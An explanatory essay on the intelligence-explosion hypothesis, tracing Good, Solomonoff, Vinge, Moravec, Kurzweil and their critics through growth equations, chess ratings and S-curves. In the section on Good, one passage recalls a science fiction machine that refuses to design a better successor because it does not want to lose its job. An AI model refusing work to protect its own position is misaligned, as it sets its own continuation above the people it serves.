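# The premise that superintelligent AI will bring exponential growth in intelligence

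## The claim and the assumptions it needs

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) greatly speeds up AI research by contributing to it. The idea rests on a loop in which people build a machine that is good at designing machines, that machine designs or helps design a better one, and the better one then does the same. Each pass through the loop is a generation. The process is usually called recursive self-improvement, even when people still do most of the work. In many forecasts, the loop raises machine intelligence exponentially or faster, carries it to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual work) and transforms the world soon afterwards.

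The statistician I. J. Good made the argument in 1965. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), describes an explosion in which "each generation of machines creates more intelligent machines in turn". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, treats this recursive self-improvement as one of four routes to superintelligence. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), it is already happening in some form, since AI companies report that their own systems speed up their research. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), argues that the growth assumptions behind the idea lack support. The last two papers could both be right, because AI could speed up AI research without speeding it up enough to cause runaway growth.

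The premise combines three claims, that AI will become very capable, that each generation will speed up the next, and that the result will change the world quickly. The first could be true even if each generation hardly speeds up the next. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5 times a year, spending on hardware 2.5 times, and algorithmic efficiency (how little computation a given level of performance needs) about 3 times. Together these multiply effective computing power by 11.25 a year, which they round down to 10, and ten years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion. People, with some help from software, have driven most of that growth so far. Computing power is also only an input to capability. If each further step in capability needs ten times the computing power of the last, exponential growth in computing power yields only linear growth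 in capability.

### Seven assumptions

For the whole premise to hold, at least seven things have to be true.

1. AI can do the work of improving AI. That work includes choosing which experiments to run and judging the results, as well as writing code. Part of it is already within reach: Genewein and colleagues point to automated searches for better network designs, AI-assisted chip design, and AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models help to search for better algorithms.

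2. Each generation's gain is large enough to keep the process going. A better designer also faces a harder problem, since its predecessors have already used the easy improvements.

3. No other input holds the process back. Research consumes computing power, data and experiments as well as thought, and a researcher running at superhuman speed still has to wait for an experiment to finish. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) finds mixed evidence on computing power. The limited data suggest that better software alone could not sustain an explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and it is unclear whether they do.

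4. Generations do not take longer and longer. Suppose the first improvement takes a year and every later one takes twice as long as the one before. Ten improvements then take 1,023 years. Nor do bigger gains guarantee shorter waits, as *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap, points out.

5. If there is a ceiling, it lies far above human level. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists several candidates, among them the limits of silicon chips, of neural networks, of the available training data, and of intelligence itself. The process might also stall earlier because of some weakness in the AI that began it. Genewein and colleagues think a plateau near human level unlikely, at least for large groups of AI systems, because people can copy digital systems and run them faster.

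6. The quantity that grows is intelligence in a sense that matters. Some models track efficiency because it is easier to measure. What they describe, Ord observes, is an efficiency explosion: the same computers run more and more researchers of the same ability. That may be a great deal, but it is a different thing from a more intelligent machine.

7. Capability turns quickly into changes in the world. The computer scientist Ed Felten, writing on the Princeton CITP blog in 2018 (CITP is the university's Center for Information Technology Policy), noted that computing power had grown roughly ten-billion-fold over several decades while its effect on society and the economy had been much more gradual.

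The claim that AI will become very capable needs only assumptions 5 and 6, provided that ordinary research can get it there. The claim that each generation of AI speeds up the next depends on assumptions 1 to 4. Assumption 7 matters only for the claim about the world.

The seven assumptions are not independent and most of them can fail by degrees, so it would be a mistake to give each one a probability and multiply them together to get a tiny number. A more capable AI might pick better hypotheses and so need fewer experiments, which would help with both 2 and 3. A shortage of computing power might slow the loop without stopping it. Still, evidence for one assumption is often weak evidence for the rest. For example, the fact that AI now writes research code is directly relevant to 1 but not very relevant to 5 or 7.

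### Self-improvement with and without a limit

Assumption 2 is easy to underrate, but a machine able to improve itself will not necessarily go on doing so without end. If capability starts at 100, on whatever scale, and every generation builds a successor 10% better than itself, capability rises to 110, then 121, then 133. It reaches about 259 after ten generations and more than 11,000 after fifty.

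If the gain instead halves each time, the first generation adds 10%, the next 5% and the next 2.5%. Chalmers uses this sequence to show how the argument for an explosion might fail. Capability rises from 100 to 110, 115.5, 118.4 and 119.9, and is about 121 after ten generations. Unlike the previous system, which grows without limit, this one never reaches 122, even though it also improves itself in every generation.

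Capability can still grow without limit if the gains shrink slowly enough. If the first gain is 10% and the next ones are a half, a third and a quarter of that, and so on, capability reaches 133 after ten generations. But it needs more than 8,000 generations to reach the 259 that steady gains reach in ten. The existence of diminishing returns, where each further improvement takes more effort than the last, therefore settles less than either side tends to suppose, because the outcome depends on how steeply the returns diminish.

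The cases are hard to tell apart early on. All three sequences begin with the same step from 100 to 110, and after two generations the steady one has reached 121 and the other two 115.5. Measurements of AI capability are so rough that this gap would be easy to miss. *What Improves, Who Drives It* makes the general point that demonstrated gains over a few generations do not imply sustained acceleration.

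### Kinds of growth

Most mathematical treatments replace the sequence of generations with a smooth curve, a simplification that matters for the most extreme results, as Ord shows. The common starting point is the equation

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k is a constant. The exponent p, which Ord writes as r, gives the strength of the feedback, that is, how much a rise in capability speeds up further rises. (Models with research effort as an input use the letter r for something else, the returns to that effort.)

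When p is 0, capability doesn't affect the speed of progress, so growth is linear, with the same amount added every year. When p is between 0 and 1, better AI speeds up research, but doubling A less than doubles the speed, so the percentage growth rate keeps falling. When p is 1, the speed is proportional to A, so growth is exponential. A then grows by a constant percentage each year, like a savings account at fixed interest. Exponential growth can be slow. Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* gives the example of an account at 1% a year, which takes about 70 years to double.

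Above 1, the percentage growth rate rises as A rises, so growth is super-exponential. In this equation, A also goes to infinity at a finite date (a singularity), because each doubling takes a constant fraction of the time the previous one took, and these times add up to a finite total.

The table starts every case at 100, with capability rising at first by 10 points a year.

| p | Kind of growth | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 10 years |
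|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 150 | 190 | 200 |
| 1/2 | Between linear and exponential | 156 | 210 | 225 |
| 1 | Exponential | 165 | 246 | 272 |
| 2 | Singular | 200 | 1,000 | Infinite |

The exponential case reaches 272, rather than the 259 in the earlier example, because growth here compounds continuously instead of once per step. With p at 2, the first doubling takes five years, each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit within ten years. Yet at five years, the singular curve is only about a fifth above the exponential one.

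Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The model is supposed to fit for a while and then break down. Felten was sceptical even of a temporary fit, writing in the first of the Princeton CITP posts that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows super-exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments that human population had done so, growing first at 0.001% a year and later at 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. Christiano has the stronger case about the past, but he also granted that growth rates cannot rise for ever.

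Super-exponential growth does not have to be singular. Ord shows that if the speed of progress is proportional to A times its logarithm, the percentage growth rate rises without limit, but A never reaches infinity at a finite date.

No value of p produces the plateau near 121. Even with p below 1, A eventually passes every level, so a power law alone cannot represent a failure of assumption 5. A ceiling requires an extra term, as in dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where A grows almost exponentially at first and then levels off at K, following an S-shaped curve. When A is a hundredth of K, the extra term reduces growth by only 1%. An exponential curve would therefore fit the early data very well, and those data could hardly be used to estimate where the ceiling is.

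### Why "exponential" depends on the scale

All of this assumes that A is a number with a definite size. Unlike temperature and distance, intelligence has no natural unit, and the choice of unit can turn one kind of growth into another. Chess is a clear example because it has an unusually good measure of skill.

Elo ratings measure chess strength. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% of the points in games between them, counting a draw as half a point. A 200-point lead gives about 76%, according to University at Buffalo teaching notes. In a Princeton CITP post, Felten plots the ratings of the best chess programs from the 1980s onwards and finds a nearly straight line, rising about 50 points a year, although computing power and chess algorithms had both improved exponentially. He then asks what would follow if designing machines were like playing chess. If the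 speed of improvement depended only on the logarithm of intelligence, intelligence would grow barely faster than a straight line, and there would be no explosion.

But the line is straight because Elo is a logarithmic scale. Under the Elo formula, a lead of D points gives odds of 10^(D/400) to 1. Each equal step in rating multiplies the odds by the same factor, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. At 50 points a year, a program's odds against an opponent of fixed strength grow by a third every year. If they start even, they are 10 to 1 after eight years, 100 to 1 after sixteen and 1,000 to 1 after twenty-four. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* describes the underlying quantity as a number of raffle tickets. Each player puts some tickets into a hat, and the owner of the ticket drawn wins. A player's Elo is the logarithm of their number of tickets, apart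 from some constants.

In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten accepted the mathematics but defended Elo as the more natural scale. Chess officials adopted it long before this debate, and the US Chess Federation spaces its classes of player evenly, 200 points apart. Ord instead treats the odds of winning as more fundamental. Neither argument seems decisive, because the federation's classes are a convention and a program with a thousand times better odds is not obviously a thousand times better at chess.

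A value of p is meaningless without a statement of how A was measured. If A grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, though both describe the same machines on the same dates. For self-improvement, the relevant scale is the one that has a steady relation to the speed of research, and nobody has established which scale that is.

A ceiling is harder to remove by changing the scale. Every chess position has a best move, so perfect play is the maximum on any scale. Felten relied on an estimate that perfect play would rate about 3,600, only 100 or 200 points above the best programs of early 2018, and predicted that progress would flatten within a few years. Ratings from current engine lists cannot test that forecast. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 4,093 on one list and 3,829 on another, which covers another form of the game.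 According to Pohl (2026), who runs a separate rating list, no realistic human Elo numbers exist for engines now that they are far beyond human strength.

A measure can even go to infinity because of the scale chosen. Ord gives the example of a system whose reliability climbs to 100%. Its average time between failures becomes infinite, although the system has only stopped making mistakes on one kind of task.

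## 1965 to 1999: Good's ultraintelligent machine and the first growth equations

I. J. Good made his original argument in a few sentences of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), a paper mostly about how brains and machines might store meaning. The argument contains no scale of intelligence and no equation. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is intellectual work, so such a machine could design even better ones. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

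Much of this follows from Good's definition, under which an ultraintelligent machine designs machines better than any person does. But Good compares the machine with individuals, and the first one would presumably be built by a large organisation. A machine could design better than the best engineer alive and still design worse than ten thousand engineers working together.

For an intelligence explosion to follow, "better" also has to mean better than the machine itself. Chalmers supplies the missing step by noting that if people designed the first machine, it is one of the machines that people can design. A superhuman designer can improve on the best of those, so it can improve on itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor. Ord calls this repetition implicit in Good's argument, though Good nearly states it in the paper's introduction, where he predicts that ultraintelligent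 machines will design all later ones.

### What Good left open

Even with that step added, the argument doesn't establish how much better each successor is, how long it takes to build, or how often the process can repeat. If each machine needed fifty years to design a successor 1% more intelligent, everything Good says before "unquestionably" would still be true, but after a century the best machine would be only about 2% more intelligent than the first.

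Good did guess at the size of the gains. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, one costing twice as much would probably be ultraintelligent. He gave no reason for the factor of two. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), he had imagined starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Spending many times as much would buy the latent intelligence of a human baby, and spending a small percentage more would buy that of a baby Newton. People would then educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a far larger and more economical one.

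He also expected the change to be sudden. In an IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), he suggested that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a critical size, so the world would go very quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many. This has not held up, since chess programs, translation software and chatbots were all useful long before any machine could take over the design of its successor.

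In 1962, Good considered the possibility that machines might become fantastic at retrieving information yet remain uninspired by the standards of gifted people. He thought it "odds on" that no such limit existed. That limit would fall below the best human minds, and he said much less about a limit above them. One of the book's editors added a different worry, that some problems, such as psychical research, might be so hard that even a very good AI would take a very long time over them.

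A machine might also refuse to design a better one. Good mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses because it does not want to lose its job. He answers that it could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

None of these passages predicts exponential growth in intelligence. In the 1962 essay, Good explains that by "explosive" he means far faster than anything before in any science. This claim about the speed of discovery could be true whether machine intelligence grew exponentially, faster than exponentially, or in one large jump followed by a plateau.

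Good's dates were wrong. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1½, which meant between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he named 1978. In the 1965 paper he thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. His description of the machine was more accurate. He expected a very large artificial neural network with many parts working in parallel, good at language and trained partly by reward and punishment, which is a fair description of the leading AI systems of 2026. He also thought that tiny radio transmitters might connect the neurons. The missed date suggests that he misjudged how hard the first machine would be to build, but it isn't evidence about what would happen afterwards.

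### Doublings that take half as long each time

Twenty years later the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff put numbers on the process in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985). The version most people know is a simplification, which Chalmers quotes from a 1996 article by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and which Ord uses as a toy model. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and that the researchers are themselves programs running on the latest computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so they do the next two years' work in one year, the two years' work after that in six months, and so on:

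2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

After n doublings, 4 − 4/2^n years have passed. Computers are 1,024 times faster after ten doublings, about a day and a half before the end of the fourth year. The twentieth doubling takes two minutes, in which the researchers would have to design the new chips, manufacture them and start running on them.

This is the p = 2 case of the equation dA/dt = kA^p, with growth occurring in steps. If the researchers benefited from every small gain at once, instead of waiting for a full doubling, A would reach infinity sooner, after about 2.9 years.

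The sum is right, but it depends on each doubling needing the same amount of labour. If each needs 1.5 times as much as the last, each takes three-quarters as long, and the total is eight years. If each needs twice as much, the researchers' extra speed only offsets the extra labour, so every doubling takes two years and growth is exponential. If each needs more than twice as much, progress slows. Economists later found that chip-making did need more and more researchers over the years, so the assumption was doubtful from the start.

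Labour is also the only input. Suppose instead that manufacturing takes six months of the first two-year doubling, and that faster thinking cannot shorten this step in later doublings. Ten doublings then take eight years instead of four. Growth settles to a factor of four a year, which is extremely fast but still exponential. Ord has since proved a general theorem about such delays.

The argument also treats speed as if it were research ability. Yudkowsky later had doubts about how closely the two go together. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he imagines Intel's engineers working with computers from 1998, or with sealed ones from 2018, and doubts that the pace of chip development would change in proportion. The example suggests that much of chip development is something other than computation, but it doesn't directly test the case of researchers who run on the chips themselves,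 because Intel's engineers still think at human speed.

### Solomonoff's own equations

Solomonoff's actual model is about the number of researchers and the price of adding more. He assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years while people do the research. Once there were as many artificial researchers as human ones, he reasoned, the halving time would itself halve, to two years. He wrote this as two equations:

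dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, with the human one counting as 1. The computing power that a dollar buys is x, which also starts at 1, and R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. The first equation is bookkeeping, since each year's money buys new researchers at the current price. The second contains the real assumption, that the percentage growth of x is proportional to the number of researchers. For people alone to double x every four years, A has to be (ln 2)/4, or 0.1733. Combining the two gives

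dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The right-hand side rises with the square of c, so c reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive R. An R of 1 means spending enough in a year, at the starting price of computing, to match the whole human community. In that case, c reaches infinity after 4.62 years. A tenth of that budget delays the date to 11.11 years, and a hundredth delays it to 21.51. The budget has surprisingly little effect because the price of computing keeps falling.

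Solomonoff's worked example began with a guess that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the human community, would have cost 100 billion dollars. If the price halved every four years, they would cost about 100 million dollars by 2025. Spending ten million dollars a year from then on gives an R of 0.1, which puts the infinite date at about 2036. The calculation assumes that the software exists. Solomonoff thought the critical bottleneck was a general theory of problem solving, which he expected to take between 1 and 50 years.

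He did not expect infinite growth either. He wrote that such results usually show that the equations have broken down, and claimed only that the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. But nearly all of this growth comes at the end. An exact solution for the ten-million-dollar budget reaches infinity after 11.0 years, rather than his 11.11. The community takes 5.3 years to double, 9.8 to grow tenfold and 10.9 to grow a hundredfold. If the equations fail one year before the infinite date, the community is only 11 or 12 times its original size. Even the hundredfold forecast therefore requires the equations to stay accurate almost until the infinite date.

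Solomonoff recognized that the weakest part of his argument was the assumption that computing costs would keep falling. They had done so only because radically new technologies kept arriving, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He could see enough new technologies coming to reduce costs by several more orders of magnitude. Beyond those, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

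In an afterthought, Solomonoff questioned his way of counting researchers. Two scientists who communicate very well achieve far more than twice as much as one, and the parts of a single large machine would communicate better than any two people can. He concluded that multiplying a machine's capacity by n should multiply its scientific output by much more than n, which would speed up the explosion. Real research teams also duplicate each other's work, which would slow it down, and he had no data on how the two effects balance.

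### Vinge's forecast

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, brought the idea to a much wider audience with *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which he wrote for a symposium sponsored by NASA. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

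When Vinge's thirty years ended in 2023, no AI system surpassed people across the board, although the means to create one arguably already existed. His wider window is still open. Vinge's date, like Good's, is for the start of the process. He based it largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, the kind of trend that Ray Kurzweil later extended much further. He reported that some participants at a 1992 workshop thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain in computing power, while others suspected they might fall short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge accepted that if the second group was right, there might never be a singularity.

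He expected acceleration by analogy with the step from animals to humans. Animals adapt to new problems roughly as fast as natural selection works, while humans can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A greater-than-human intelligence would run such simulations faster still, and would create even more intelligent successors "on a still-shorter time scale". Good had not claimed that the time between generations would shrink. The analogy makes it plausible that a better kind of mind could bring one large increase in speed, but it gives much less reason to expect a series of increases, each coming sooner than the last.

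Vinge used "singularity" to mean the point at which existing models of the world stop working, which doesn't require any quantity to become infinite. He also distinguished two kinds of superhumanity, exposing a weakness in the doubling argument. He called a mind weakly superhuman if it was like a human mind but ran faster. Strong superhumanity would involve a different quality of thought. To illustrate the difference, he imagined a dog that thinks far faster than normal and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?"

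Chalmers also treats speed and intelligence as independent, so that either could explode without the other. The dog example does not refute the doubling argument, because human-level researchers can already design computers, and a thousand years of their research would surely produce something. But speed alone does not guarantee the step from faster computers to more intelligent ones.

### Moravec's threshold

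The roboticist Hans Moravec supplied the missing mathematics in a short note, *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999). He let W stand for the world's knowledge and V for the speed of computers, and assumed that V = e^W, so that each equal addition to knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor. If people add to knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law (the regular doubling of computing power). If computers also contribute, in proportion to their speed, then dW/dt = 1 + V, and speed goes to infinity at a finite date.

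For a long time this curve is almost indistinguishable from Moore's law. If people alone would double computer speed every two years, then 14 years before the curve reaches infinite speed, computers are less than 1% faster than under Moore's law. Three years before, they are about 55% faster. A long record of steady exponential growth is therefore weak evidence against a later explosion, and it isn't evidence for one, since the same record would fit a world in which computers never contribute anything.

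Moravec thought that V = e^W was "surely too optimistic". New knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, so the gains do not all multiply together, and searching a growing store of knowledge takes computing power. He therefore tried weaker assumptions. V = e^√W still produced a singularity, and so did V = W², which he justified by supposing that the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge. V = W produced exponential growth without a singularity.

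Which of these formulas is right depends on how much human effort Moore's law has required. If a constant workforce kept it going, e^W is about right. If the workforce had to grow exponentially, V is just a power of accumulated effort, with an exponent above 1 only if speed grew faster than effort. Moravec's note contains no data on that effort.

Ord restates the threshold in terms of generations. If the first generation takes two years and every generation needs the same amount of thinking, the total time depends on how much faster each machine is than the first.

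| Speed of the nth machine, relative to the first | Time for 10 generations | Time for 1,000 generations | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no speed-up) | 20 years | 2,000 years | Infinite |
| n | 5.9 years | 15 years | Infinite |
| n² | 3.1 years | 3.3 years | 3.3 years |
| 2^(n−1) (doubling) | 4 years | 4 years | 4 years |

The total time can be finite even if speed grows less than exponentially from one generation to the next. It is enough for the nth generation to be n² times as fast as the first. A speed-up of n is too slow, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum. The dividing line is only slightly above n. Speed-ups of n log(n) and n log(n) log(log(n)) are also too slow, but raising the log(log(n)) factor to any power above 1 makes the total time finite. Even with a speed-up of n, the machines are a thousand times faster after 15 years, and their speed is still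 growing exponentially.

In 1999 Moravec had been unsure what happened between V = W and V = W². He settled the question in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003), which he wrote to replace the earlier note. Lowering the exponent towards 1 only postpones the singularity. If dx/dt = x^p and x starts at 1, x becomes infinite at time 1 when p is 2, at time 10 when p is 1.1, and at time 100 when p is 1.01. He also found the non-singular exception that Ord describes, in the form dx/dt = x(1 + log x), and showed that squaring the logarithm brings the singularity back.

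The threshold matters less in practice than in the mathematics. With p at 1.01, x has already grown by a factor of 10^30 halfway to the date when it becomes infinite. A real technology would almost certainly have reached some physical limit long before then.

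## 1999 to 2012: Kurzweil's exponential trends and the objections to extending them

Good's argument starts from a machine that can do research, but the inventor Ray Kurzweil reached a similar conclusion by extending a historical trend. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), he argued that technology improves exponentially, that the history of computing demonstrates this, and that by about 2050 the same trend will let $1,000 buy as much processing power as all human brains combined. The trend could continue even if people designed every new chip and machines never improved themselves. Kurzweil did expect machines to contribute later, and he calculated that scientists a million times more intelligent and a million times faster would make a century of progress in an hour. But he treated this as a result of the trend, and his dates for computing power don't depend on it.

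### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil compared 49 calculators and computers, from the tabulating machines of the 1890 US census to the personal computers of about 2000. For each one, he worked out how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, after adjusting for inflation. Exponential growth gives a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but these points curved upwards. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and was doubling every year by 2001.

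The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only the last. Kurzweil accepted that every technology eventually stops improving, but held that a new one takes over when the old one nears its limit, so computing as a whole keeps growing. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes, to follow. He argued that growth accelerates because each stage supplies better tools for building the next, as when engineers use computers to design computers, and because a technology that works well attracts more money. He called this pattern the law of accelerating returns and applied it to biological evolution as well as technology.

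To turn the graph into dates, he fitted a curve to it:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

He then estimated the brain's processing power at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. The curve reaches this figure in 2023 and the figure for ten billion brains in 2049. Even if the true figure for one brain is a thousand times higher, the first date is delayed by only eight or nine years, because the curve is so steep by then.

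Kurzweil's two most famous dates are 2029 and 2045. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has often predicted that AI will match people at everything they can do by 2029. He expects that merging with machines will have multiplied people's effective intelligence a billionfold by 2045, which he calls the Singularity. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) defines the Singularity as a period of change so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. This definition is much harder to check than the older one, the arrival of machine superintelligence, and *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* also criticizes it as vaguer.

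Kurzweil also made the broader claim that the 21st century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. This assumes that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and it counts each decade at the rate reached by its end, which gives 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is about 14,800. The correction hardly matters, though, because computing speed per dollar is by far the better evidence, since it has a unit of measurement and progress in general does not.

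### Fast growth without infinity

Kurzweil's mathematical model resembles Moravec's. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge grows at a speed proportional to V. Together these give ordinary exponential growth, as in Moravec's case V = W. To match the upward bend in his data, Kurzweil added the amount of money spent on computing, N, and assumed that it too grows exponentially:

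dW/dt = cNV

The percentage growth rate of W is now proportional to N, so the growth rate itself grows exponentially. This is double-exponential growth. It is super-exponential, but W stays finite at every date. (The solution printed in the 2001 essay has the square of time in its exponent, which is slower than a double exponential. An appendix to the 2005 book corrects it.)

Kurzweil knew that a slightly different equation, dW/dt = W², would make knowledge infinite in a finite time. He rejected it because the double exponential fitted his data and because infinite knowledge seemed implausible in a world with finite matter and energy. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (Kurzweil, 2006), he wrote that discussions of infinity were "not relevant". He was comparing the Singularity to a black hole's event horizon, a boundary that is hard to see past, rather than to the infinite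 density at its centre.

All of the acceleration in Kurzweil's model comes from N, the spending on computers. If that spending levels off, the equation gives ordinary exponential growth again. Spending on computers cannot outgrow the rest of the economy for ever, so even on Kurzweil's own assumptions double-exponential growth is temporary, although he did not stress this.

### Curves that flatten

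The physicist Theodore Modis objected that nothing real grows exponentially for long. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012), he argued that natural growth follows an S-shaped, or logistic, curve. A rabbit population in a fenced field grows exponentially while grass is plentiful, then more slowly, and finally levels off.

The table compares an exponential with two S-curves. All three quantities start at about 1 and at first double every year.

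| Years | Exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 8 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 511,856 |

After six years, the lowest figure is only 6% below the highest. Someone whose measurements were accurate to 10% couldn't tell whether growth would stop at a thousand, stop at a million or continue. They couldn't detect the higher ceiling for another ten years. Similarly, Modis found that an exponential fits cumulative US oil production from 1859 to 1951 about as well as an S-curve, and that the two curves separated only when production had reached about 20% of the S-curve's ceiling.

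Modis tried to work out how much growth remained in Kurzweil's trends. When a process reaches 13% of its ceiling, an exponential overshoots its S-curve by 15%, a gap he considered too large to miss. The ceiling is then between seven and eight times the current level. The arithmetic is right, but a trend that still looks exponential must be below 13%, so it has at least a sevenfold increase ahead and possibly far more. Modis based his upper limit on a different idea, that a process below about 10% of its final size cannot seriously affect society, just as a seedling is still small enough for a rabbit to eat. This is much less convincing, because the effect on society presumably depends on the current size of the process rather than its final size. In the last column of the table, the process has already grown a thousandfold after ten years but has reached only 0.1% of its ceiling.

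His own forecasts show how hard it is to find a ceiling. He wrote that internet use in the United States had already reached its ceiling, at 72% of the population, but more than 90% of Americans now use the internet. When he fitted world population since 1900, he got an S-curve that levels off below ten billion, but fitting population since the time of Christ gave him a ceiling of 1.75 trillion, around the year 2700.

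Kurzweil's reply to the general objection is that S-curves follow one another. Unlike rabbits confined to one field, engineers can move to a new technology, and in computing they had done so four times. Hydraulic fracturing has since had a similar effect on American oil, taking production to new records. But four successions in one industry don't establish a law, especially when people discuss that industry because the successions happened. Airliners improved rapidly for half a century, but today's fly no faster than those of the 1960s.

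Modis answered that a series of S-curves can itself make up a larger S-curve. For instance, chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, until none were left. He proposed detecting the larger curve from the length of its waves, which in his model are longest near the middle and get shorter again towards the end. By this model, if products change three times as often as they used to, the technology behind them is about 87% exhausted. Kurzweil also saw new technologies replacing old ones ever more quickly, but took this as a sign of acceleration. Shortening cycles therefore can't settle the dispute without a measure of how much each cycle achieves.

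Jeff Hawkins, who founded the company that made the PalmPilot and later worked on theories of the brain, applied the objection directly to self-improvement. He thought a computer that could design faster computers "might accelerate the rate of improvements for a while", but that limits on the size and speed of computers would end the acceleration. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, which quotes his remarks from *Tech Luminaries Address Singularity*, replies that physical limits exist but leave room for enough intelligence to transform the solar system. Both could be right. Hawkins is describing an intelligence explosion followed by a plateau, so the important question is how high the plateau would be.

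### Milestones chosen in hindsight

Kurzweil also charted turning points in the history of life and technology, such as the first cells, the first mammals, agriculture, printing and the internet. The gaps between them shrink from billions of years to decades. The obvious objection is that somebody had to choose the events, and people remember recent history in more detail than ancient history. This alone could produce the pattern. Suppose a historian lists one major event from 1,000 years ago, one from 500, one from 250, one from 125 and so on. The gaps halve each time and approach zero at the present day. A historian using the same method in 1800 would have found history accelerating towards 1800.

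Kurzweil defended the trend by arguing that it appeared even when he combined fifteen lists that different people and organisations had compiled using different criteria. Modis, who had collected the lists, acknowledged that only twelve were independent. One had come without dates, so he added them himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. One source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. More lists would not solve the problem, since their compilers all lived at about the same time and would share the same bias towards recent events.

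In his 2006 response to an essay by the writer Kevin Kelly, Kurzweil conceded much of this. He agreed that nobody can validly extend a straight line into the future on a chart with two logarithmic axes, and wrote that the only point of the charts was to show that acceleration had happened. The charts therefore don't support the dates 2029 or 2045.

Modis extended the trend after converting the milestones into amounts of change. An exponential fit predicted the next milestone in 2009 and the one after in 2015, with a new one every six days by 2022 and infinite change less than a year later. A logistic fit predicted the same two milestones in 2033 and 2078. The exponential forecast has clearly failed. The logistic forecast is harder to judge. If the chatbots of 2022 and after are a milestone comparable to the transistor, they arrived about a decade earlier than it predicted.

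### The complexity brake

The Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves raised a different problem in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a 2011 article in *MIT Technology Review*. They accepted that hardware might keep improving but doubted that understanding would keep up. In a passage quoted in Kling's *The Complexity Brake*, they say that the deeper scientists go into natural systems, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more they have to expand and complicate their theories. They called this the complexity brake and thought it would be severe for the brain, where evolution has shaped every structure for a particular job, whereas a computer has billions of identical transistors.

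AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out the argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or build something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain in detail by 2045 would require neuroscience to speed up massively, because researchers have only begun to explore the subject.

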